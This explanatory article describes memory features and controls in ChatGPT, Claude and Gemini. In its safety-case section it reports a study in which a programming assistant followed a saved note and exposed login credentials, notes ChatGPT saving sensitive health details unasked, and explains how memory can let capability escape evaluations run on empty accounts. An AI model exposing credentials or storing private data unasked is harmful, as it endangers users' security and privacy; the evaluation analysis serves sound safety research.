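# Memory controls in commercial AI assistants since 2024

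## What an assistant keeps between conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can draw on information from earlier use in a new conversation. This information is generally called persistent memory. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the feature for a small share of ChatGPT users, gives the example of a user who once mentions owning a neighborhood coffee shop and later asks for help with a social media post without describing the business again. Anthropic and Google have since built their own versions into Claude and Gemini. All three companies let users view and delete what the assistant keeps, and switch memory off.

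### Weights, context and stored text

A language model gets its general abilities from its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts before release. After release, the weights of a frontier model stay fixed, as the AI news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and a user who praises or corrects the model in a chat does not change them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper on systems that do keep learning, starts from the same premise that developers deploy language models as "mostly static artifacts".

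Anything the model's weights do not supply has to come from the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, in its developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. The window holds the user's messages, the earlier replies, any documents or search results, and material the app inserts before the user types anything. In August 2026, flagship Claude models could take a maximum of a million tokens (fragments of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users. The app sends the whole window again at every turn. If a conversation grows too long, the app has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, which may drop details.

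A new conversation therefore contains nothing from the old one unless the app inserts it, which is how persistent memory works. In the tutorial's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the app inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The first version of ChatGPT's memory was equally simple. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, the software developer Willison (2024) published the instruction that ChatGPT received at the start of every conversation. It described a tool called "bio" that would keep any text the model sent to it and add that text to the model's context in later conversations.

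Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory research, call a store of this kind nonparametric memory because it sits outside the model's parameters, or weights. They rate such stores as the easiest kind of memory to inspect and delete from, and memory held in the weights as the hardest. When a user clicks delete, the provider can remove a note from a database because it is a separate item, but nobody can identify which of a model's weights hold one fact about one user.

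### Writing, reading and retaining

Stored text passes through several stages, and a setting may affect only one of them. The write path determines what gets stored. A user can ask the assistant to remember something, the assistant can save a note on its own, or a background process can summarize old chats. The live store holds the text that the assistant can still read when it answers. The read path determines what returns to the context window when a new conversation needs it.

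Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide the process similarly and add a final stage, the model's use of what it has read. They also devised a way to find which stage is at fault when an assistant gives a wrong answer. They first run the system as it is, then replace its retrieval with one that always finds the relevant entries in the assistant's own store. Finally, they bypass the store and give the model the original passages from the history. If accuracy jumps at the second step, the system had stored the information but failed to find it. If accuracy jumps only at the third, the system had dropped or garbled the information when writing it to the store. If the error persists through all three steps, the fault is in how the model uses the text. Writing is the difficult stage because the system has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will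 ask.

Providers also hold material that never returns to the model. In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* stated that the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories (separately stored entries about the user) for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. The provider does not use these retained copies to personalize answers, but they matter a good deal for privacy because people with access to its systems could still read them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that keep information across sessions, notes that "state written but never read is inert", so the logs do not affect what the assistant can do, which only the write path and the read path can change.

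Even when a ChatGPT user has switched memory off, OpenAI may still draw on the user's context for safety and security purposes in a few high-risk cases. It is unclear from the help page whether the chat model itself reads that context. OpenAI may also use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, so material from a conversation can affect the weights of a later model. This happens slowly, through a training process that serves all users. A reset deletes all of a user's stored memories at once but does not undo training.

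### A preference and a routine

An assistant's memory can hold quite different kinds of content, including procedures for a task and personal facts about the user. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant each month to match a small firm's invoices against the payments in its bank statement. In the first chat, the assistant matches on amounts alone and pairs several invoices with the wrong payments. In the second, the bookkeeper notices that one supplier collects three or four invoices in a single direct debit, and they add a step to group them. In the third, they find that credit notes have to be deducted before matching, and that differences of a few cents on foreign invoices are due to rounding, not errors. By the fourth month, they have a fixed order of steps that gives the right result, with a short list of unmatched items for the bookkeeper to check. The assistant stores these steps along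 with a fact from another chat, that the bookkeeper is vegetarian.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal memory, which holds a user's circumstances and preferences, such as a meal preference, from procedural memory, which holds reusable ways of acting, such as a workflow for the messaging app Slack. Ding and colleagues distinguish the two by how the assistant uses each entry after retrieving it. It treats a preference as a standing instruction about how the user wants it to behave, whereas a procedural skill is something it can carry out. A bad skill therefore has consequences as soon as the assistant runs it, for instance if the skill was saved before a firm changed banks.

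The vegetarian entry tells the model which kind of menu to write, but any current model can already write a meatless menu. If the entry is deleted, the bookkeeper can restore it in four words. Deleting the invoice steps is more serious because the model goes back to matching on amounts. Unless the bookkeeper kept a copy, the two have to repeat some months of trial and error. Stored procedures can also help with tasks the model already completes some of the time. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in one set of web tasks, they raised the average success rate from 74.5% to 79.0% and cut the average number of steps from 25.2 to 20.2.

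The two kinds of memory are harder to separate than the example suggests. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about a new version of ChatGPT's memory, compares two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names a particular flash trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. The memory supplied only facts about equipment, but ChatGPT could not have given the second answer without them. Procedures also depend on facts about the user. The invoice steps are right for this firm because of how one of its suppliers collects money. In the benchmark that Qin and colleagues built, 303 of the 360 tasks that called for action needed both kinds of memory. Because they designed the benchmark to combine the two, the share does not show how often ordinary users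 need both, but it does suggest that a setting to keep one kind and discard the other would be hard to build. It is more practical to compare two entries by how much work it would take to replace each.

### Accumulated capability and the inability argument

Accumulated capability is what an assistant can do only because of material stored during use. The reconciliation routine is a harmless example. This matters for safety because developers sometimes defend releasing an AI system by pointing to what it cannot do.

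Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) named this defense and first stated it in full in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, a format that several British industries already use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is an infant, while other arguments are like showing that the robber is in jail or does not steal.

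To make the argument, a red team (testers who act as attackers) first lists the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm. It then designs safer stand-in tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not cause the real harm. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task), and that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there. The developer must also show that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Systems must also remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period for which the safety case holds.

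Clymer and colleagues illustrate that last condition with a change to the weights: a model that cannot help to make a biological weapon might infer missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the same problem in a coding model whose weights update whenever users accept or reject its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model that anyone tested. The paper correctly treats memory and document retrieval as different mechanisms, but a memory store can produce a similar gap without changing the weights. An evaluator normally opens a fresh account or calls the model directly, so the store is empty, while someone who has used the assistant for half a year has the same weights but different material in the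 context window. An evaluator who tested the reconciliation task in the first month would record a failure, even though the bookkeeper would get a correct ledger in the fourth.

How much the gap matters depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations may teach a model more than a page of notes could, and a model that still fails afterwards is unlikely to succeed because of its notes. The risk is greater if the evaluator skipped fine-tuning, or if the memory store holds something the demonstrations lacked, such as the quirks of a particular system that a user has explored over many sessions. Memory is also irrelevant for abilities the model already has without it, because a safety case can't rest on inability there. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest mostly on inability and that later ones would need other arguments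 as models crossed more danger thresholds.

There is direct evidence that the same model behaves differently once its memory has filled. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave office assistants a growing history of ordinary tasks, froze the memory at several points, and tested the assistants on the same requests each time. They also ran every request without memory, and attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the run without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. The rate of such answers rose as the history grew, with no attacker involved. In one case, a programming assistant saved a note on how to run a health check on a service, followed the note in a later session, and exposed login credentials. The largest effects come from requests the researchers picked because they had already caused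 trouble in a pilot, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at a lower level. The study measured unsafe behavior rather than new ability, but a test of accumulated capability would need the same comparison between a model with its memory and without it.

More memory does not always make an assistant more capable. Zhu and colleagues ran ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and found that accuracy on questions about the past generally fell as the history lengthened. Summaries lost details, similar entries crowded out the right one, and old values remained after an update. A test that starts with empty memory can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well an assistant will perform later. The bookkeeper's assistant may do better than its test result in the fourth month and worse in the twentieth,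 once it also holds notes on three other clients.

### The stated purpose of the controls

OpenAI presented its first memory controls as a matter of user choice and privacy. In a section of its February 2024 announcement headed "You're in control", it says users can switch memory off, ask ChatGPT to forget something, delete single memories or clear them all. It also offers temporary chats, which neither use memory nor appear in the history, and a setting that keeps content out of training. In a later section on privacy and safety standards, OpenAI says it is working to reduce biases and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks.

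The examples fit that purpose. They include a format for meeting notes, a toddler who loves jellyfish, and a kindergarten teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons. The example closest to a routine is for business customers. A user uploads data for a monthly review, and ChatGPT produces the preferred charts with three takeaways each. In the announcement, OpenAI presents growth in what the assistant can do only as a benefit and describes none of the controls as a limit on it. OpenAI says that memory "will get better the more you use it", and makes a similar promise about ChatGPT as a whole in an April 2025 update to the same page.

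A control built for privacy may still work as such a limit, since deleting a note removes it from the live store whatever the user's reason. But the user has to delete the note itself. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it, so a bookkeeper who deleted all four invoice chats could have left the routine in place.

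## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write and recall memories

Whether an assistant saves a detail such as a bookkeeper's invoice routine depends on the product and the date. In 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of short notes and left out much of what users mentioned in passing. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all created memories from ordinary conversation, though they stored them in different forms.

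| Date | Assistant | What starts a write | Form of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | A request, or a detail that ChatGPT picks out during the chat | A list of separate saved memories |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | The same, plus a background process that reads the chat history | The saved list plus synthesized memory |
| 2025 | Claude | A background process that runs every 24 hours | One summary of all chats outside projects |
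| June 2026 | ChatGPT | A background process | Synthesized memory that changes as time passes |
| August 2026 | Claude | A request, or a detail that Claude picks out during the chat | Short files, one for each topic |
| October 2026 (date of Google's description) | Gemini | A request, or an automatic process that uses past chats | Instructions from the user, plus insights from chats |

### Saved memories and Dreaming in ChatGPT

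ChatGPT's first memory feature, which became generally available in April 2024 after the February trial, saved entries only during conversations. According to OpenAI, it relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". No background process revised the entries, so unless the user or a later chat corrected this one, ChatGPT might still be recommending restaurants in Singapore in September.

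OpenAI later added ways to manage a long list of saved memories. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 describes these controls in *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article on the June 2026 release. ChatGPT ranks memories by how recent they are and how often the user talks about the subject, then moves the lower-ranked ones into the background so that the store does not fill up. Users can search and sort the entries, change their priority, or restore an earlier version of the whole list.

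In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composed memories from the user's chat history. It could pick up details such as a camera model or a hotel preference from a conversation about something else, so users no longer had to flag them. OpenAI ran this first version, Dreaming V0, alongside saved memories because it was not good enough to replace them.

Dreaming V3, the 2026 version, can work without the saved list. Gangwar (2026) reported on June 5 in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI was releasing V3 to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and the Free and Go plans to follow within weeks. The wider release depended on reducing the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users, which OpenAI had cut about fivefold. OpenAI also used the savings to raise memory capacity for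 paying users.

ChatGPT combines information from many conversations into a synthesized memory, which it keeps revising in the background. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A memory summary page shows the highlights and lets the user correct a detail, add one, or tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. The page leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on, so a detail's absence from the page doesn't confirm that it was deleted.

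ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's help page in late October 2026. It does not search the whole history for every reply. It can also use memory to write a web search, so a search for restaurants may include the user's city or diet. A "Sources" list may appear below the answer with the chats, files or emails that contributed to it, though not necessarily all of them. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history.

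ChatGPT's memory can also draw on material from outside the chats, including custom instructions, files in the user's library, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. 爱范儿 reported that in June 2026, files and Gmail were available to Plus and Pro users in some regions, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users had to connect Gmail themselves. If a bookkeeper did so, ChatGPT might use details from an email about how a supplier collects payment, even though nobody had pasted that email into a chat.

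OpenAI now calls saved memories "legacy saved memories" and lets users switch back to them where the option is available. In healthcare and regulated enterprise workspaces, the new system is off by default, and an administrator has to make it available.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI tested each generation of ChatGPT's memory against three goals. The first is to carry useful context forward. When a user asks about underwater flash equipment, for example, ChatGPT gets credit if it correctly uses what it knows about the user's camera. The second is to follow preferences and constraints. If a vegetarian user asks for meal ideas, ChatGPT should suggest vegetarian ones. This goal also covers instructions about replies, such as a request not to mention a certain person again, and preferences that users only imply, for example by saying where they live. The third is to stay current. The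 right answer to these questions changes over time, as when someone who has returned from Singapore asks where to order dinner.

爱范儿 gives the success rates from OpenAI's internal evaluation:

| Goal | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
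| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The recall score measures whether ChatGPT can find and use facts about the user. ChatGPT failed more than half of the recall questions in 2024 and about one in six in 2026. The score does not measure how well ChatGPT carries out a procedure it worked out with a user in earlier chats, so it could reach 100% while ChatGPT still matched invoices on amounts alone. To test the invoice routine, an examiner would have to give ChatGPT a new bank statement and check the resulting ledger.

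The low 2024 score for staying current is unsurprising, since no process updated the list. ChatGPT still got a quarter of these questions wrong in 2026.

OpenAI compared the systems as Plus and Pro users would have experienced them, so if the models that wrote the answers also improved between 2024 and 2026, part of the gain comes from them rather than from the memory system. OpenAI also chose the goals and built the tests, so the scores are best read as measures of progress on the problems it set out to fix, especially stale entries. Zhu and colleagues found stale entries in other memory systems too.

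### Claude's daily summary and topic files

Anthropic announced memory for work teams in 2025. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, an Anthropic help page from shortly before September 9, 2026, describes both the older design, which the company now calls legacy memory, and its successor. In the older design, Claude combined the main points of the user's conversations into a single summary, which it updated every 24 hours. The app supplied this summary as context for every new conversation outside a project (a workspace with its own separate memory). Because of the daily update, something a user mentioned in the morning might not reach another chat until the next day. To avoid the wait, the user could tell Claude to change the summary, and the change applied to the next conversation.

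In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary for most users with topic files. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, explains that Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude has the new date in the next conversation. Users can also tell Claude to "remember this". The files are short, and users can read, edit or delete each one from a list on the settings page. If a user corrects a company's old name in one file, the correction applies to every later conversation.

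The older summary focused on work: the user's role, projects, technical preferences and communication style. According to Anthropic, the topic files also cover the people and places in the user's life.

With topic files, the bookkeeper can easily check a short file on invoice matching and remove a wrong step without touching anything else. But Claude has to write the file during the chat, before it is clear which steps will last. The bookkeeper's routine took shape over several months, so Claude would have to find and revise the file each time the routine changed. A background process that looks across several months of conversations has more information to use, though it may drop details when it compresses them. Anthropic did not publish scores like OpenAI's with the launch, so it is hard to tell which design does better.

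Claude shares memory between chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks such as building a budget or a slide deck, so information from either is available in the other. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user explains once how their team defines its metrics, and Cowork applies the definitions in every quarterly review deck it builds afterwards. Cowork uses memory only when it runs in the cloud, not when it runs on the user's own computer.

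Claude's memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. On the Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until an owner turns it on for the organization. Anthropic does not offer it to organizations with public-sector or custom data retention agreements, or with agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Claude also has an experimental feature that lets users import memories from another assistant or export Claude's own as a backup. When Anthropic moved users to topic files, it let them export their old memory until September 9 and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten. Someone who kept a copy can restore an invoice routine in a minute or two, even on another company's assistant.

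### Searching old chats

Claude can also use chat search to recall information it never wrote to memory. When a user asks about an earlier discussion, Claude searches past chats, retrieves the relevant passages and adds them to the current context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and Claude's answer links to the chats it used.

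In late summer 2026, Anthropic offered chat search on paid plans, where it was on by default. Free users got topic files but no search. Claude could search all chats outside projects from an ordinary chat, but within a project it could search only that project's conversations.

Chat search suits procedures because it returns the original wording. A summary might record that the user reconciles invoices monthly, while the old chat still contains the order of the steps and the reason for each one. The bookkeeper can ask Claude to match October's payments the way they did in September, and Claude has a good chance of finding the method even if no topic file mentions it. However, the user has to know that the earlier chat exists and describe it well enough for the search to find it. With Dreaming, ChatGPT brings in relevant context without being asked.

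### Gemini's instructions and insights

Google announced new personalization features for Gemini in 2025. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, describes several kinds of stored material. The simplest kind is the instructions a user gives Gemini, which Google calls "Saved info" in some regions. Gemini uses them to customize its replies and complete scheduled actions and other tasks. They remain until the user deletes them.

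If the Memory setting is on, Gemini also refers to past chats and uses them to generate what Google calls personalized insights, which are derived memories much like the text that dreaming produces. Eligible users can open a memory summary to see, edit or delete what Gemini has learned about them, or ask "What do you know about me?" in a chat. Google lists Memory among the features for which it relies on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection law.

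Like ChatGPT, Gemini can use information from outside its chats, though Google has far more services of its own to draw on than OpenAI does. Users can connect Gmail, Google Photos and other apps so that Gemini can look things up in them. Eligible users can also opt in to Personal Intelligence, a feature that uses data from some of these apps to shape Gemini's answers. Users can import chats from other AI services into Gemini.

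The instructions are the safest place for the bookkeeper's routine, because the bookkeeper chooses the wording and the instructions stay in place until the bookkeeper removes them. The insights take less effort, but Gemini has to infer from several chats which steps matter.

### Who starts a memory

Two studies of real accounts found that users rarely made an explicit request to save a memory. By contrast, OpenAI said that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as "remember", which suggests that users started most of them.

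In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, nearly all of whom lived in the United States or Europe. They recruited participants through the research recruitment website Prolific and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Each participant obtained their data from OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated it. The files record every call to the "bio" tool, so the researchers could pair each memory with the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

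Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching that message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found one in 84 of the messages, or 4%, and conclude that ChatGPT acted on its own in the other 96% of cases.

A word search of this kind might count a message about a grocery store as a request, and it would miss "call me Sam from now on", although the user plainly wants ChatGPT to remember the name. The paper also lists only English terms, and 30 of the 65 people with memories mainly used another language.

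*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026), a study of health privacy, used a broader search. Its data came from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who joined through the crowdwork site Clickworker and exported their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Zaman and Hoque compiled trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors and different spellings, they also accepted text at least 80% similar to a listed phrase. They chose this threshold after reading 200 messages. A looser one picked up casual questions such as "do you remember the news?", and a stricter one missed obvious typos. They counted 7,051 memory updates from 766 users; 4.64% of the updates followed a request and 95.36% were automatic.

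The two studies reached almost the same figure in different countries and with different word lists, so a gap in the English list is unlikely to explain the result. But both looked only at the message immediately before each memory was saved. If a novelist asks ChatGPT at the start of a session to keep track of all the characters, the entries it saves an hour later count as automatic. The 95% therefore includes some memories that users wanted or had asked for.

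The participants were also atypical users. All of them were willing to hand over their entire chat history, and Zaman and Hoque point out that exporting it takes some technical skill. They may confide in ChatGPT more than other people do, which would affect what the memories contain. There is less reason to think they ask ChatGPT to remember things more rarely than others do.

ChatGPT was still selective about what it wrote. Dash and colleagues counted 22,971 user messages in the conversations that produced at least one memory, which works out to about one entry for every eleven messages. In Zaman and Hoque's data, at most about 4% of the 179,057 conversations led to a memory update. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's remark about strong cues if most of the cues were statements about the user's life rather than instructions to remember something.

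Most entries stayed close to what the user had written. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compare each memory with the user's earlier messages. It rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. About half of all entries described a state of mind, most often something the user wanted. Neither study counted entries that record a way of doing a task, like the bookkeeper's routine.

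Both studies cover saved memories only. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026, ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default and, as far as they could tell, no longer included them in exported data. Researchers would need another method to repeat the count for Dreaming V3. Since a background process now writes the memories, explicit requests probably account for an even smaller share of them.

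Users can still influence what ChatGPT stores by how they word their messages. Dash and colleagues trained smaller models to warn users what ChatGPT is likely to remember and to suggest less revealing questions. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test of about 36 messages, human reviewers judged nearly all the rewritten versions more private, and ChatGPT's answers remained useful in about nine out of ten cases. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT then saved fewer memories.

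### What the companies keep out of memory

Claude has the most explicit rules about content. By default, it does not save details about sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn sensitive topics on. If the user does so, Claude saves such details from then on and shows a notice each time, but does not go back to earlier chats for them. According to Anthropic, turning the setting off again removes the sensitive items Claude has saved.

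Claude does not save some details even if the user asks it to, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. For instance, it could save the order of the bookkeeper's steps, but not the number of the account a supplier collects from.

OpenAI tried to steer ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details unasked, but only partly succeeded. In Dash and colleagues' data, GPT-4o labeled 7% of memories as containing what the GDPR calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and ethnic origin. About a third of the participants had health information in memory. GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. But 7% is roughly 140 entries, and the researchers' word search detected only 84 requests to save anything. Unless the labels or the word search were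 badly off, ChatGPT must have saved a good part of the sensitive material unasked. In October 2026, OpenAI warned users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

Zaman and Hoque report a much higher figure, with health disclosures in 41% of memories, but most of these were details such as age or occupation, which the researchers counted as background to a health question. The language model that did the labeling also gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, which the researchers reserved for text without personal health data, so the two results cannot both be right. Just under 4% of all memories mainly concerned symptoms or stigmatized conditions such as mental illness.

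Google is more permissive with Gemini, which may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers when Memory is on. Google suggests using a temporary chat for anything the user does not want Gemini to remember. Neither study includes a comparable count for Claude or Gemini, because Zaman and Hoque found no separate memory record in the data they exported from those services. Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data, so a similar study of Claude may be possible.

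Almost all these exclusions protect the user's privacy. According to its launch announcement, however, Anthropic also bars Claude from storing anything that violates the company's Acceptable Use Policy, even with sensitive topics turned on. This rule could stop some harmful know-how from building up in the topic files. But it applies only to memory, and on paid plans chat search uses the old conversations, so a later search might still retrieve a harmful answer that Claude should have refused to give. The rule also depends on Claude recognizing the violation, which is difficult when each saved step looks harmless by itself.

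## Temporary chats, off switches and project limits

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users restrict memory without deleting their chats. A user can keep one conversation separate, switch memory off for the whole account, or confine it to a project. Some controls stop the assistant from writing new memories, some stop it from reading old ones, and others do both. If the assistant cannot read the bookkeeper's stored invoice routine, it goes back to matching invoices by amount. If it can read memories but not write them, it still follows the routine but adds no new steps.

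| Control | Reads existing memory | Writes new memory | Later use of the chat itself | Date of description (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: temporary chat, Personalized | Yes | No | Only if the user saves it | Late October |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat, Unpersonalized | No | No | Only if the user saves it | Late October |
| ChatGPT: Memory off | No | No | Yes, once Memory is back on | Late October |
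| ChatGPT: locked chat | Yes | Not for regular chats while locked | Yes, after a permanent unlock | Late October |
| ChatGPT: project-only memory | From the same project | For the same project | In the same project | Early December |
| Claude: incognito chat | No | No | No | Late November |
| Claude: Memory off for one chat | No | No | Yes, through chat search | Late November |
| Claude: pause | No | No | Yes, through chat search | Late August |
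| Claude: chat search off | Yes, but cannot look up old chats | Yes | Only through memory | Late August |
| Claude: project | From the same project | For the same project | In the same project | Late August |
| Gemini: temporary chat | No | No | No | Late August |
| Gemini: Memory off | Saved instructions only | No insights from chats | Google does not specify | Late October |
| Gemini: Keep Activity off | Google does not specify | No insights from new chats | No | Late October |

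### Temporary and incognito chats

When OpenAI announced memory in 2024, temporary chats did not use it. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI added a choice between two kinds of temporary chat, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A Personalized chat can use existing memories, plugins (connections to other apps) and custom instructions (directions the user has written for every chat). An Unpersonalized chat uses none of them. The user must choose before sending the first message and cannot switch later. Neither kind creates or updates memories while it remains temporary, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from late October.

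The default for personalization in temporary chats has changed since the launch. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in a hands-on check on August 29, a temporary chat started without personalization unless the user turned it on. By early December, personalization was on by default and ChatGPT remembered the user's choice, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. Someone who learned in 2024 that temporary chats ignore memory may now get answers that draw on it, and so may a researcher who opens one to test ChatGPT with an empty memory.

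If the bookkeeper matches October's invoices in a Personalized temporary chat, ChatGPT can use the stored routine, including the step that groups one supplier's direct debits. If the bookkeeper then adds a step because another supplier now sends refunds as separate transfers, ChatGPT won't keep that step after the chat and will use the old routine in November. In an Unpersonalized chat, ChatGPT would have started by matching amounts alone, and the bookkeeper would have had to explain the whole routine again.

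The bookkeeper can still keep the new step by saving the chat. This turns it into a regular chat, even if it began as Unpersonalized, and ChatGPT can then use it to personalize later answers if Memory is on. OpenAI says saving may also add some uploaded files to the user's Library. ChatGPT's memory can draw on Library files, so saving the chat could make the bank statement available to it as well as the routine.

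Temporary chats also work with GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI plans to retire. If a GPT sends data to an outside service, that service handles the data under its own privacy policy and may keep it longer than OpenAI would. For example, an accounting service could still store invoice details from a chat that has disappeared from ChatGPT.

Claude does not read or write memory in incognito chats, and it skips them when it searches old conversations. The user cannot convert an incognito chat into a regular one or reopen it after closing it. Claude can still see the user's personal preferences and custom styles, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, a help page from late November. The bookkeeper's instruction to "group direct debits by supplier" applies in an incognito chat if it is in those preferences, but not if it is only in a topic file.

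In the new Claude interface, incognito chats cannot create files or run code. Claude can still explain how to match invoices or work through pasted figures, but it cannot run a script over several hundred transactions or produce a spreadsheet.

Anthropic offers a narrower control for users who only want to leave memory out. Turning off "Memory" in the "+" menu before the first message stops Claude from using or adding to memory in that conversation. The chat stays in the history, and Claude can still find it when searching from another chat. The control also works inside projects, where incognito chats are unavailable. If the bookkeeper works out a better routine in such a chat, Claude won't record it in a topic file, but on a paid plan it can retrieve the steps next month if asked.

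In late August, Gemini did not personalize its responses in temporary chats or save anything from them for later personalization, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Users also could not use Gems, which are customized versions of Gemini, or most connected apps, including Gmail, in these chats. Temporary chats were available only on personal accounts.

These modes remove tools along with memory, so they are a poor way to measure what memory contributes. If Claude reconciles a ledger in a regular chat but fails in an incognito one, it may have lacked either the remembered routine or the ability to run code. Turning off the "Memory" switch for a single chat gives a fairer comparison. ChatGPT's Unpersonalized mode also makes memory's effect hard to isolate, because it drops plugins and custom instructions as well as memories.

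### What builds up in one long session

Temporary and incognito chats limit what passes between conversations, but material still builds up within each one. A correction made in the first hour can improve an answer in the fifth. A bookkeeper could go through four months of bank statements in one Unpersonalized chat, and by the end ChatGPT would have the same steps in its context window as an assistant that had stored them month by month.

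In a very long conversation, the app's summary of the early part may leave out a step. Google says Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context when the chat is temporary or Keep Activity is off, so a step the bookkeeper explained on Monday morning may be missing by Tuesday afternoon. Some procedures also take time to discover. One afternoon's work cannot show how a supplier will react to a disputed invoice six weeks later, unless the bookkeeper already has records of similar disputes.

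The user can also copy the result from one incognito chat to another. Anthropic tells users to save anything important before they close an incognito chat. If the bookkeeper saves the steps in a document and pastes them into the next incognito chat, Claude can use the routine again without ever having stored it in memory.

### Off switches and pauses

Switching Memory off in ChatGPT stops it from using memories to personalize responses but leaves past chats in place. If the user switches Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history, according to OpenAI's help page from late October. OpenAI makes no exception for chats held while Memory was off. Suppose the bookkeeper switches it off in September, adds two steps to the routine in chats over the next two months, and switches it back on in November. ChatGPT could then create memories of both steps from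 those chats.

Some accounts have two separate settings instead, one for saved memories and one for chat history. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The original chats remain, and ChatGPT can still use saved memories, so the bookkeeper can turn off this setting without losing the invoice routine if it is on the saved list. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history".

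Pausing memory in Claude, by contrast, keeps the existing topic files but stops Claude from using or adding to them. When the user unpauses memory, Claude does not create memories from chats held during the pause. In the same example, when memory resumed in November, Claude would have the August version of the routine but neither of the new steps. Resetting memory instead of pausing it would have deleted the August version too.

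Claude's pause is the better design for a user who wants to keep chats from a certain period out of memory. A ChatGPT user who switches Memory off to do this has to delete those chats before switching it back on, or use temporary chats from the start.

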